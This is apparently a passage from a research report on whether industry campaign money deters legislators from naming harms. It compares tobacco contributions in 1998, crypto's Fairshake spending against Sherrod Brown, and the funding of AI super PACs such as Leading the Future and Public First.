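The public leaned toward the bill but did not care much about it. In a Wall Street Journal/NBC News poll taken after the vote, 56% of Americans said the Senate should have passed it and 39% disagreed. But 52% said a lawmaker's vote on tobacco would make little difference to their own vote in the fall. Republican strategists expected higher turnout among conservatives than among suburban mothers worried about underage smoking. In the spending models' terms, naming the harm was popular but had low salience, so a senator lost little by opposing the remedy.

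The ads may have contributed by changing what Republican leaders thought voters believed. On June 9, conservatives at a Senate lunch handed out a survey showing that voters rejected the bill by 57% to 34%. Time reported that the tobacco industry had paid for part of the survey and that its questions described the bill unfavorably. McConnell had told Lott in the spring that he had to pass something, but by June he was telling him that the party could safely let the bill die.

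However, suspicion of the bill may predate most of the advertising. NBC News' *Cudgel or compromise on tobacco?* cites an April poll in which 70% of Americans thought the bill's supporters mainly wanted tax revenue and only 20% thought they mainly wanted to cut teen smoking. NBC presented this as opinion from before the ad campaign, but the companies told the FEC that their ads had started in March, so the first ads could have caused some of that suspicion.

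Party politics, regional disputes and Senate rules also played a part, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill*. California Healthline reported that House Republicans were calling the bill "dead on arrival" a week before the Senate killed it, and that Speaker Newt Gingrich could not imagine his members voting for a $600 billion increase in the size of government. A senator who expected the House to reject the bill had less reason to take a risk for it. The industry's money was one of several pressures against the bill, and nobody can say whether three votes would have changed without it.

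### Do contributions change votes?

Senators with weaker voting records on tobacco control had received more industry money, but that doesn't show how much the money affected their votes. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids scored all 100 senators on eight votes related to the bill. According to CancerNetwork, the 43 with the lowest scores had received an average of $34,083 from the industry since 1987, compared with $8,108 for the 50 with the highest. A senator from a tobacco-growing state, or one who generally dislikes taxes and regulation, might have voted the same way without the money. Burden, in *Personal roots of representation*, also found that personal values, experiences and interests shape what members of Congress do on tobacco and other issues.

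Donors' motives can also change over time. Through the mid-1990s, the tobacco industry's contributions in California favored whichever party was in power, which suggests that the companies wanted access to the people writing the laws. In the 1997–1998 cycle, Republicans received 81% of the money although Democrats controlled both houses, according to a 1999 study from the University of California, San Francisco. That looks more like support for allies. The study also found that legislators who received more money supported the industry more, but either pattern of giving would produce that association.

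Monardi and Glantz (1998), in *Are tobacco industry campaign contributions influencing state legislative behavior?*, tried to separate cause from effect. They took contributions to legislators in several states from public disclosure records and asked informed people working on tobacco control in each state to score the legislators' policy positions. They then estimated two equations at once, one for how money affects a legislator's score and one for how the score affects the money. Legislators who received more had more pro-industry scores, and the researchers concluded that contributions influence behavior.

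This method is better than a raw comparison, but it needs a factor that changes how much money a legislator receives without affecting his views on tobacco, and such factors are hard to find. The scores are also a weakness, because people who work on tobacco control often know who takes tobacco money and may have rated those legislators more harshly for it. Stanton Glantz was also a longtime critic of the industry, though that doesn't show whether the estimate is wrong.

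In *Where there's smoke there's money*, Luke and Krauss (2004) compared the votes of 527 members of Congress on 49 tobacco-related bills from 1997 to 2000 with the money each had received from 17 tobacco PACs from 1993 to 2000. Contributions totaled $6.8 million, or about $13,000 per member. Republicans voted with the industry 73% of the time and Democrats 23%. Members who received more money voted with the industry more often, even after controlling for party, state and the amount of tobacco farming in the state. Each $10,000 was associated with a 9.8% greater likelihood of a pro-tobacco vote for Democrats and 3.5% for Republicans.

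Those effects are small compared with party differences. The average Senate Democrat received $6,057, which by this estimate would raise the likelihood of a pro-tobacco vote by about 6%, while the gap between the parties was 50 percentage points. Some of the money arrived after the votes, so it may have been a reward for them. The study also does not control for differences within a party, so if the companies gave more to the most conservative Democrats, the estimated effect of money would include the effect of those Democrats' conservatism.

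Wright (2004), in *Campaign Contributions and Congressional Voting on Tobacco Policy, 1980–2000*, found that members' views on business and regulation explained the industry's success better than PAC money or the votes of members from tobacco-growing areas did. Contributions had only sporadic and limited effects on cigarette taxes and regulation, but they did appear to have some influence on agricultural questions, such as price supports for tobacco farmers. This makes sense if contributions have the most influence on narrow questions that few voters follow.

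Wright's result is consistent with the weak link between contributions and votes that Ansolabehere and colleagues found in Congress more broadly. But controlling for ideology can hide some of the influence of contributions. Researchers usually infer a legislator's ideology from votes on other issues, so if years of business contributions had made a member more pro-business in general, the control would absorb that effect.

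*Cannabis industry campaign expenditures in Colorado, 2005–2021* partly addresses the timing problem by comparing legislators' votes in the 2017–2018 session with the money they had received beforehand. Each $10,000 was associated with a rise of 0.457 points on a scale from −1 (against the industry) to 1 (with it). The votes cannot have caused the earlier donations, but donors can often tell how a candidate will vote, so they may have given to candidates who already favored the industry.

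The tobacco studies support at most a modest effect of contributions on votes about taxes and regulation. Wright's controls are stronger on the main point in dispute. None of the studies measured what legislators said.

### The harms senators could still name

Tobacco money did not silence senators on the dangers of smoking in the 1998 floor debate. In the Congressional Record for May 21, a senator called the companies "the worst corporate villains in America" and spoke of people "poisoned by tobacco". He was criticizing the bill because he thought its limits on damages protected the industry. After the vote, Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa said in NBC News' *Will tobacco vote hurt Republicans?* that "Big tobacco owns the Republican party". McCain accused his colleagues of putting their debts to the industry ahead of children.

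By then, denying the harm of smoking was politically riskier than acknowledging it. When Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president in 1996, said that smoking might not be addictive, Clinton and the Democrats used the remark to hurt his campaign. Lott remembered this, according to Time, and it was one reason he let the bill get as far as it did. The bill's opponents mostly avoided arguing about health. Senator Phil Gramm of Texas said that the bill was "taxing blue-collar Americans", and McConnell talked about trial lawyers.

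The companies' ads took the same approach. In one, they asked how a tax increase of more than half a trillion dollars on working people was going to stop kids from smoking. They thereby accepted that kids smoke and that somebody should stop them, and moved the dispute to taxes and whether the remedy would work. This was harder to answer than a denial would have been, since amendments had by then added tax cuts and other spending to the bill. Even John Kerry, one of its leading Democratic supporters, asked where the money to stop kids from smoking had gone. Bill Novelli, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, tried to move the argument back, insisting in the group's *New Ad Challenges False Tobacco Ad…* that the debate was "about kids, not money".

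The narrower bill that Republican leaders proposed afterward still treated smoking as a harm but offered different remedies: FDA regulation of nicotine, an end to tax deductions for tobacco marketing, and incentives for states to take driver's licenses away from teenagers caught smoking. House Republicans had said that their alternative would not raise the price of cigarettes by one cent. Respondents to the survey that circulated before the vote had preferred a candidate who put fighting illegal drugs ahead of raising cigarette taxes, which suggested another substitute.

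Research suggests that the industry did this habitually. In 1994 it campaigned for a California ballot measure called the Uniform Tobacco Control Act, which would have repealed the state's tobacco control laws while appearing to strengthen them, according to a UCSF case study described by CancerNetwork. The companies also supported seemingly independent groups that presented opposition to regulation as the will of ordinary citizens, which gave lobbyists a way to reach policymakers who would not meet with cigarette makers. *The Policy Dystopia Model*, a study of the industry's political activity, describes the industry's recurring argument that regulation will fail and cause damage elsewhere, for example by increasing smuggling.

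Whether senators got their arguments from the industry is less clear. Republicans had campaigned against taxes and big government for decades before 1998, so their words would probably have matched the ads anyway. There is a stronger case that the industry influenced their tactics, because its money helped pay for the survey that showed senators the argument would work. Harm to children has a similar place in AI politics, as a danger that almost everyone is willing to name.

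Tobacco is an imperfect comparison for AI because by 1998 the evidence that cigarettes kill was overwhelming and lawsuits had exposed what the companies knew. A senator who named the harm could not be called an alarmist. Experts dispute the danger of losing control of AI systems, so legislators who warn about it lack that protection. Pressure that failed to quiet senators on lung cancer might still quiet legislators on loss of control.

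### From contributions to super PACs

The contribution studies also measured the smaller part of the industry's spending. The $6.8 million that 17 tobacco PACs gave to members of Congress over eight years was about a sixth of what five companies spent on ads against the 1998 bill in a few months. The Wall Street Journal suggested at the time that hard-hitting ads might be worth more to the industry than donations. In 1998, companies could already run unlimited issue ads, but they could not yet fund ads for and against candidates like those super PACs now run.

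In the states, too, tobacco money went mostly to committees that could accept unlimited amounts. Of the $96 million that tobacco interests gave to state-level campaigns in the 2005 and 2006 cycles, 91% went to ballot measure committees, according to the National Institute on Money in State Politics (2007). Tobacco interests still lost five of the seven ballot measures they fought in 2006.

By 1998 many candidates were refusing tobacco contributions. A fundraiser for 20 House Republicans told the Journal that more than half of the members he worked with were declining tobacco money, although none had done so two years earlier. Candidates cannot refuse independent expenditures, however, so a super PAC can defend a candidate who would be embarrassed to take its check, or attack one who never sought its support.

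A simple comparison exaggerates how much tobacco contributions change legislators, because the money goes to legislators already friendly to the industry. Attack ads create the opposite bias because they target opponents, often the most outspoken ones. A researcher who compared legislators attacked by an AI super PAC with the rest would probably find that the targets name more AI risks, and might conclude that attacks make people speak up. It is safer to compare what the same legislator said before and after the threat.

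When McCain ran for president in 2000, the National Smokers Alliance ran ads against him in South Carolina and planned more for Virginia because of his 1998 tobacco bill. Three tobacco companies had originally funded the group, but by then they had withdrawn their support and disowned the ads. California Healthline reported that McCain said he was "honored by the attacks by the people who addicted our children" and hoped the group would spend more. He was a nationally known senator with a reputation for defying his party, so his response is little evidence of what a first-term House member would do.

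## Crypto's super PAC and the Senate races of Sherrod Brown

By 2024 the cryptocurrency industry could legally pay for the kind of candidate ads that cigarette makers could not run in 1998. It spent more than $130 million on that year's congressional races, including about $40 million to defeat one senator, Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Congress then passed the industry's first major bill. In 2026 Brown ran again, the industry spent about $64 million to keep him out, and he won. The case gives better evidence about deterrence than the tobacco contributions do, because Brown talked about crypto before and after the industry first spent against him, and Congress voted on crypto several times between the two elections.

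### How Fairshake worked in 2024

Most of the money came through Fairshake, a super PAC whose backers include the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its two affiliates are Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats. In 2024 Defend American Jobs spent $40.1 million to help Bernie Moreno, Brown's Republican opponent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Campaign cash buys Big Crypto allies on Capitol Hill*. Protect Progress spent $10 million each on two Democratic Senate candidates, Ruben Gallego in Arizona and Elissa Slotkin in Michigan. Moreno, Gallego and Slotkin all won.

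Fairshake had made its reputation a few months earlier by attacking Katie Porter, a Democratic representative running for the Senate in California. It spent about $10 million on ads against her before the March primary, and the ads did not mention crypto. Porter finished a distant third, so she might well have lost without them.

Talking Points Memo's *Why Are Any Democrats Supporting a Bill*, a critical opinion piece, describes how Angela Alsobrooks, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maryland with no evident interest in crypto, responded when Fairshake signaled that it might use the same tactics there. She filled in a questionnaire from Stand With Crypto, an industry-backed group that grades politicians. She said she had no experience of crypto trading, but agreed that the industry supported "millions of jobs" and that falling behind in it would endanger national security. After winning,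 she cosponsored the industry's stablecoin bill. The timing suggests that she feared an attack, though she may also have hoped for support. The questionnaire supplied the arguments she endorsed, so the industry shaped what she said about crypto and may also have deterred her from opposing it.

Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) summarizes a New Yorker article by Charles Duhigg, in which a former Coinbase employee said that Fairshake had almost no interest in explaining crypto and that it was about "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection".

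Attacking a politician on an unrelated subject suits that aim. Few people vote on crypto, and an ad about it might remind viewers why they distrust it. A Pew poll cited in the Associated Press' *Crypto spent millions to defeat Sherrod Brown and elect allies* found that 55% of American adults call it a "very risky" investment. An ad on another subject can use whatever polls worst for the target, and it gives the target little chance to defend their record on crypto. Other politicians can still learn from the filings who paid for it. The weakness is that targets can also tell voters who paid, as some candidates did in 2026.

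### What Brown's defeat proved

Brown chaired the Senate Banking Committee from 2021 to 2025. He held hearings on harm to consumers and on criminal uses of crypto, and said in 2023 that Congress "can't let the crypto industry write its own rulebook". He kept criticizing the industry during the 2024 campaign and lost by just over 3.5 percentage points.

Fairshake claimed credit almost immediately. Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, wrote that Washington had learned that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". At an industry conference in August 2025, Senator Tim Scott of South Carolina, Brown's successor as committee chairman, thanked the audience for "getting rid of Sherrod Brown".

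These claims are more confident than the evidence justifies. Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points on the same ballot, so Brown ran well ahead of his party and still lost. The race was close enough that the money could have decided it, but so could many other things. Scott's chairmanship did not depend on Brown's defeat, because Republicans won a 53-seat Senate majority and would have taken over the committee even if Brown had kept his seat. The industry's opening in Congress came mostly from the change of majority and from a president who supported crypto.

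However, a threat's effect depends on what legislators believe about it. A Democrat in a competitive state could not tell how many votes Brown lost because of the ads, and had good reason to avoid being targeted by similar ones.

### The stablecoin bill

Congress first took up the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, digital tokens that issuers promise to keep equal in value to a dollar or another stable asset. The Senate Banking Committee approved the bill in March 2025 with some Democratic votes, and it seemed certain to pass.

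In early May Gallego led eight other Democrats in withdrawing their support for the GENIUS Act, although he had received $10 million in help from the industry six months earlier. The Intercept (2025) reported that they wanted stronger provisions on money laundering, foreign issuers, national security and the safety of the financial system. White, in *GENIUS Act stablecoin bill stalls in the Senate*, attributes the growing opposition to a stablecoin launched by World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. An Emirati state-owned firm was using it for a $2 billion deal, from which the president stood to profit. Democrats who voted to block the bill included Gallego, Alsobrooks, Kirsten Gillibrand of New York and Andy Kim of New Jersey.

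All four of these senators voted for the revised bill on June 17. It passed by 68 votes to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate passes landmark cryptocurrency bill with Democratic help* (2025). Alsobrooks told reporters that negotiators had made "many, many changes" (Fortune, 2025). The Democrats who changed their votes had won concessions on some of the harms they had named, but the revision did little about the president's own business, the issue that had done most to stall the bill. The revision tried to apply ethics rules to special government employees, an effort that The Nation (2025) dismissed as symbolic.

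The votes on the main crypto bills show how Democratic support rose and then collapsed:

| Vote | Result | Democrats in favor |
|---|---|---|
| House, earlier market-structure bill, 2024 | Passed | 71 |
| Senate, GENIUS Act, June 2025 | 68–30 | 18 |
| House, GENIUS Act, July 2025 | 308–122 | 102 |
| House, Clarity Act, July 2025 | 294–134 | 78 |
| Senate, motion to advance the Clarity Act, September 2026 | 49–50, with 60 needed | 0 |

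Democratic support in the House rose by only seven votes between the 2024 market-structure bill, which passed before Brown's defeat, and the Clarity Act, which passed after it in 2025 (2024 figure from DL News; 2025 figures from House Republican Cloakroom, 2025). The two bills are similar enough to compare. If Brown's defeat had terrified the party, support should have risen more. But what happened to Porter may already have frightened some members, and the president's crypto businesses gave Democrats a new reason to vote no. Membership also changed between the two votes.

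### What Democrats said about the money

The clearest testimony about fear comes from Representative Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat. The Nation quotes his account of an earlier House vote to overturn an agency rule. Casten said that none of the Democrats he spoke to disputed that the measure was terrible policy, but many told him they held vulnerable seats and did not want crypto money spent against them, a prospect they called "really scary."

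His account is close to a textbook case of deterrence, because the members he described recognized the harm, admitted it to a colleague and voted with the industry's threat in mind. But the account is secondhand and names nobody. A member who liked the bill might prefer to tell a disappointed colleague that she voted out of fear.

Democratic operatives and industry advocates used a private chat to coordinate their lobbying of senators for the GENIUS Act, according to Jacobin's *Dems Are Being Pushed to Support Crypto for Political Gain* (2025). They conceded that "Trump's corruption is manifesting dramatically in crypto" but spoke of "political suicide" when discussing the choice facing Democrats. When NOTUS asked Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, whether the lobby had affected her party's support for the Clarity Act, she answered, "Of course it has" (*Cryptocurrency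 Industry Courts Democrats by Pouring Millions Into Elections*).

Senators who received the money gave a different account. Slotkin told the Washington Examiner's *Crypto PACs still targeting Sherrod Brown even after he softened criticism* (2026) that the industry had backed her for her House record and her knowledge of the subject, and that she did not "owe anyone a vote on anything". The explanation that the industry chose candidates for their existing records fits Slotkin better than it fits Alsobrooks, whose interest in crypto apparently began during the campaign.

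### The Clarity Act and a threat that failed

The industry cared more about the Clarity Act, which would split oversight of crypto between the Securities and Exchange Commission and the smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission, with the smaller agency getting most of the authority. According to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), critics saw this as a way to escape scrutiny, which industry executives denied.

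By the summer of 2026 Fairshake had well over $100 million to spend, and its backers wanted a recorded vote before deciding how to divide the money between the parties. "You have to hold it on the record for the PAC funding side," an executive said in Semafor's *Crypto, and its cash, gets snarled in the Senate*. A funder can punish legislators for opposing it only if it knows who they are, and private doubts or a stalled negotiation do not reveal that. Legislators who fear punishment therefore have a reason to avoid the vote. The Intercept (2026) reported that Democrats were nervous about the industry's money as the vote approached, and they delayed it until after the August recess.

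Legislators also pressured the industry. In May a Republican strategist complained in Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) that the industry was not investing in his party's effort to keep control of Congress, even though Republicans had led on crypto legislation.

The Senate failed to advance the Clarity Act on September 15 by a vote of 49 to 50 (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). Every Democrat who voted opposed the bill, along with four Republicans, one of whom switched for procedural reasons. The industry had regularly threatened what Davis-Diver's *The Big Crypto Whiff* (2026) calls "an Ohio repeat". It still lost the votes of Alsobrooks, who had helped to move the bill out of committee in May, and Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who had voted for the GENIUS Act and was seeking reelection in a closely divided state.

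Since 2025, the president's crypto income had become a central Democratic campaign issue, reaching $1.4 billion in his second term by Davis-Diver's count. In July he endorsed an ethics clause that would expire when he left office, and White reports that Alsobrooks called it "an unserious offer". Senate Democrats circulated a poll in which 84% of Democratic primary voters had an unfavorable view of crypto-backed candidates. The bank lobby also objected to a provision that might draw deposits away from banks, and three of the Republicans who voted no cited community bank lending.

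The party also voted together, which made the threat harder to carry out. A fund can punish one senator who breaks ranks, but it cannot afford to attack a whole caucus, and few of these senators were at risk. Ossoff was the only Democratic senator seeking reelection in a vulnerable state. He led in the polls and had $42 million on hand at the end of May, against his opponent's $2 million. The result shows that a large fund and a recent victim were not enough to hold votes once the bill had become unpopular with the party's voters. It is much weaker evidence of how a single Democrat would have voted if the others had been divided.

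### Harms that stayed in the debate, and harms that faded

Crypto's critics in Congress kept naming its harms. During the GENIUS debate, Richard Durbin of Illinois warned of "very little protection for consumers", according to Roll Call's *Senate passes stablecoin bill* (2025). In the summer of 2026, even seven of the most pro-crypto Democratic senators, including Gallego and Alsobrooks, called for stronger provisions on consumer protection, illicit finance, market integrity and the ethics of elected officials.

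The president's own holdings came to dominate discussion of crypto's harms. In a Senate speech preserved by GovInfo, Jeff Merkley of Oregon said Trump had planted a "Government for Sale" sign on the White House lawn. This harm appealed to moderates because it concerned the president's conduct and not the product. *Vindman Supports Bipartisan Digital Assets Legislation* (2025), from the office of Rep. Eugene Vindman, shows how easily support for crypto fit with criticism of Trump. On the day the House passed both bills, the Virginia Democrat praised the technology's potential, backed the legislation and led 24 colleagues in a letter about presidential corruption. He could denounce Trump without opposing Coinbase, at least until Democrats made ethics a condition of their votes.

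Dangers to the wider economy received less attention. Gallego's group had listed the safety and soundness of the financial system among its reasons for withdrawing support in May 2025. By 2026 Mark Hays of Americans for Financial Reform, which favors stricter regulation, was warning that "some of the scariest things have nothing to do with Trump". He meant the risk that lightly regulated crypto could destabilize the whole financial system. Fear of the industry may have contributed to that shift, but politicians' usual preference for a scandal over a technical risk would have too.

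Brown himself changed more clearly. When he began his comeback in August 2025, he said that "cryptocurrency is a part of America's economy" and that he wanted it to expand opportunity without putting Ohioans at risk. By April 2026, his campaign manager was giving the Washington Examiner a version that still mentioned opportunity but not risk, and that promised "an open mind". The campaign did not answer detailed questions about whether his views had changed. Brown offers the clearest before-and-after comparison of any politician in the crypto fight, with a $40 million attack in between. He might have concluded that crypto was no longer a useful issue in Ohio, but the 2024 race would have contributed to that conclusion.

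Softening his position on crypto did not protect Brown. Sentinel Action Fund, a conservative super PAC, and its sister group had already put $8 million into opposing him, and Moreno mocked him as "the ultimate political cicada". If funders attack a critic who has gone quiet, other critics have less reason to do the same. The industry may have judged that Brown would return to his old position once elected, or that sparing him would make its threats look negotiable.

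Some of the industry's supporters in Congress also went silent. In July 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing on Wall Street to promote the Clarity Act, and no Democrat attended. Two of the absent Democrats, Ritchie Torres of New York and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, had cosponsored the bill and benefited from crypto spending. Neither explained his absence to Davis-Diver. If they stayed away because their own voters had turned against crypto, the threat of losing a primary silenced the industry's supporters much as outside money had silenced its critics.

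### The 2026 rematch

Brown won a special election against Jon Husted, a Republican whom Ohio's governor had appointed to the Senate. The crypto industry spent more than $40 million supporting Husted and another $24 million opposing Brown, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Fairshake and its affiliates accounted for most of that, having spent more than $55 million by October 21 (Political Wire, *Crypto Megadonors Up Spending to Beat Sherrod Brown*, 2026).

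Here is how prominent targets of crypto money fared in the two cycles:

| Candidate | Race | Crypto spending to defeat the candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katie Porter | California Senate primary, 2024 | About $10 million | Lost |
| Sherrod Brown | Ohio Senate, 2024 | About $40 million | Lost |
| Juliana Stratton | Illinois Senate primary, 2026 | $10.3 million | Won |
| La Shawn Ford | Illinois House primary, 2026 | $2.5 million | Won |
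| Oliver Gilbert | Florida House primary, 2026 | $2.1 million | Won |
| Al Green | Texas House runoff, 2026 | More than $4 million, for his opponent | Lost |
| Dan Osborn | Nebraska Senate, 2026 | About $13.5 million | Lost |
| Sherrod Brown | Ohio Senate, 2026 | About $64 million | Won |

Each result has other possible causes. Illinois governor JB Pritzker endorsed Stratton and gave at least $5 million to a super PAC supporting her, according to DL News. Green ran against another incumbent, Christian Menefee, in a redrawn district. Osborn was an independent in a heavily Republican state. In Ohio, Brown ran in a strong Republican year in 2024 and a strong Democratic year in 2026, and both results followed the national trend. If the money had little effect in 2026, it may also have had less effect in 2024 than people assumed.

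### How to win 92% of the time

A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or roughly 92%. After 2024 it had claimed 91%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. White is a critic of the industry, and deciding which races were competitive takes judgment, but her total of 84 wins in 92 races is close to Fairshake's.

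Safe races can produce such a record almost regardless of skill. A fund that won nine of 18 competitive races, no better than a coin toss, and also supported 72 candidates who were certain to win would have a record of 81 out of 90, or 90%. Supporting sure winners is also cheap. By White's figures, crypto super PACs spent $10.4 million in 31 general elections on favorites who won, an average of about $335,000 each. Fairshake's record looks quite different when weighted by money, since about half of the $154.5 million it spent in 2026 supported candidates who lost.

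Spending on safe seats raises Fairshake's win rate, but it also rewards friendly legislators and may earn access to them. The resulting reputation for picking winners can frighten legislators who don't check how competitive the races were. Party strategists presumably do check, and for them the more important number is how often the candidates Fairshake attacks lose.

White argues that the industry's leverage in Congress came largely from fear of its dominance and that the losses have significantly reduced that leverage. She is probably right about senators in competitive states, who have now seen a candidate win despite $64 million in opposing spending. Even a fund with Fairshake's resources could pay for only a few campaigns of that size. The industry had about $260 million for the cycle and has roughly $90 million left.

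House members have less reason to relax. Of the $48.5 million that crypto super PACs spent in competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million supported winners. Menefee beat Green in a safely Democratic district, and Gizmodo reported that Fairshake used the result as a warning to other politicians. Fairshake can still afford many attacks costing $2 million to $10 million each, and a member whose only real contest is the primary cannot count on a national wave to save her.

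Armstrong and other advocates attribute the industry's influence to voters. He has said that many Americans own crypto and want clear rules for it, and that there is "no constituency" for opposing it. After 2024, Fairshake's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, said that voters had rejected Brown's agenda. Gallup's finding that about one in four men under 50 owned crypto in 2025 gives this account some support. But most of the ads did not ask people to vote on crypto, so it is hard to tell from their success or failure what voters think of it.

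### Why AI may be different

Vlasto now helps lead Leading the Future, the AI industry's main super PAC network, which has borrowed much of Fairshake's approach. That approach worked best when few voters cared whether a senator talked about crypto. Armstrong was largely right that a critic of the industry gained little by speaking up in 2024. In the spending models, the reward for naming the harm was close to zero, so even a modest threat could outweigh it. The threat became much weaker when Democratic voters came to associate crypto with Trump.

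Public concern about AI is broader than concern about crypto. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans supported AI safety rules even if they slowed development, and a Pew poll that found Democrats and Republicans about equally worried. But people can support a policy in a poll without it mattering much to their vote, as supporters of the 1998 tobacco bill discovered. Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom Leading the Future chose as its first target, expected AI to matter more to voters as people lost jobs, paid more for electricity because of data centers or had harmful experiences with AI. Voters can notice these harms for themselves, so a legislator who warns about them may gain enough support to offset an attack. A legislator who warns about loss of control has to persuade voters that the danger exists before she gets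 any credit for naming it.

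## The AI industry's spending networks and the risks their messages mention

When Leading the Future introduced itself in August 2025, it promised to spend $100 million supporting politicians who favor AI and opposing those it thought were holding AI back. In a press release quoted in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), the group said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Its two leaders, Vlasto and the Republican consultant Zac Moffatt, warned of "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down, keep American workers from benefiting and create a patchwork of rules. From the start, the harms the network named were ones that regulation might cause.

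### Who funds Leading the Future

Four people have supplied nearly all of the network's disclosed money. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in White's tracker of FEC filings, lists $80.8 million in receipts for the 2026 elections. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Other well-known backers gave far less. NOTUS found $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway and $250,000 from a company belonging to Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

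Most of the money goes first to the lead super PAC, which passes it to Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, began running ads for candidates who favor data centers in mid-October 2026. The affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors.

The network spent $37.6 million in 50 races. Half of that supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats and 22% opposed Democrats. Nearly all of the opposing money, $8.2 million, went against one candidate, Alex Bores. Deterrence predicts a single conspicuous attack like this, so the spending partly matches it. But the network also spent $29 million helping candidates it liked, which fits selection better.

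### Public First and the limits on Anthropic's gifts

Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Former Representatives Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, lead it. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, funds three super PACs. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that the nonprofit had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans, and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC.

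Anthropic has given the nonprofit Public First Action $40 million in two equal gifts, in February and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) says both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", though Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first as money to back candidates. If Public First Action has followed Anthropic's restriction, the $24.3 million it sent to its super PACs came from other donors, whom it has not named.

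The restriction probably matters less than it seems. Anthropic can fund educational work that other donors would otherwise have paid for, leaving them more money for elections. The company's staff also gave as individuals. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million, and that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First PAC in the second quarter of 2026. Public First PAC then sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was spending heavily to support Bores.

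Public First's three super PACs had spent $20.8 million by July, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. Three-quarters of it supported Democrats and 23% supported Republicans. Only $98,000 went to opposing anyone, so Public First has mostly rewarded and protected candidates rather than punished them.

Two smaller groups are on opposite sides. Guardrails Alliance, founded by Democratic organizers, supports stricter safety rules and had about $400,000 on hand at the end of June. Innovation Council Action, backed by White House adviser David Sacks, favors a single national framework for AI, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Axios reported that the group planned to score lawmakers on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. A scorecard makes a threat clearer by showing legislators what the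 group expects of them.

### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for AI money range from about $50 million to more than $200 million. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reached the highest figure by adding up what the two main networks said they had raised, but found that they had spent only $44 million by the end of June. The main estimates count different things:

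| Amount raised | As of | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50.8 million | End of 2025 | Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) | Leading the Future's super PACs, from FEC filings |
| $125 million | End of 2025 | CNBC | Leading the Future's own figure |
| More than $140 million | April 2026 | Axios | Leading the Future's own figure, with affiliated groups |
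| More than $80 million | June 2026 | Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) | Public First Action's own figure |
| $107 million | August 2026 | Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* | AI-focused PACs, from White's tracker |
| More than $180 million | September 2026 | Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits |

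Leading the Future announces larger totals than its filings show, partly because its totals include pledges. *The Influence Machine*, a commentary critical of the network, describes the $140 million as "contributions and commitments". The announced totals may also include money for Build American AI, a nonprofit, which does not appear in the super PACs' receipts. According to NOTUS, such a nonprofit can run ads about a candidate's record on AI and file only its annual tax return, if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat". Koltai attributes the $125 million figure to FEC filings, but it matches the group's announcement, and the filings add up to much less.

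Transfers between committees can also inflate the totals. Leading the Future had sent $20 million each to Think Big and American Mission by the fall of 2026, so adding up the receipts of all three committees would count $40 million twice. Public First PAC also sent nearly all the money it disbursed to other committees.

Reported spending totals differ partly because they come from different dates. A newspaper story republished by ArcaMax in June put the AI networks' total at more than $37 million. WYSU (2026) reported $43.3 million for congressional races in mid-July, using data from the research group OpenSecrets. By mid-August, White's tracker showed $55.5 million for federal races, according to Jenkins.

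Filed spending best measures what the groups did, but the announced totals may be a better guide to what legislators feared. A House member deciding whether to sponsor a bill sees headlines about $140 million and is unlikely to check how much of it has reached a bank account. Leading the Future also still had $34 million in reserve in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an Intercept analysis.

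### OpenAI's account of its ties to Leading the Future

OpenAI says Leading the Future does not represent it, despite the Brockmans' $25 million. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directs Leading the Future nor has visibility into its operations. It adds that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the company, traces similar earlier statements to WIRED and The New York Times.

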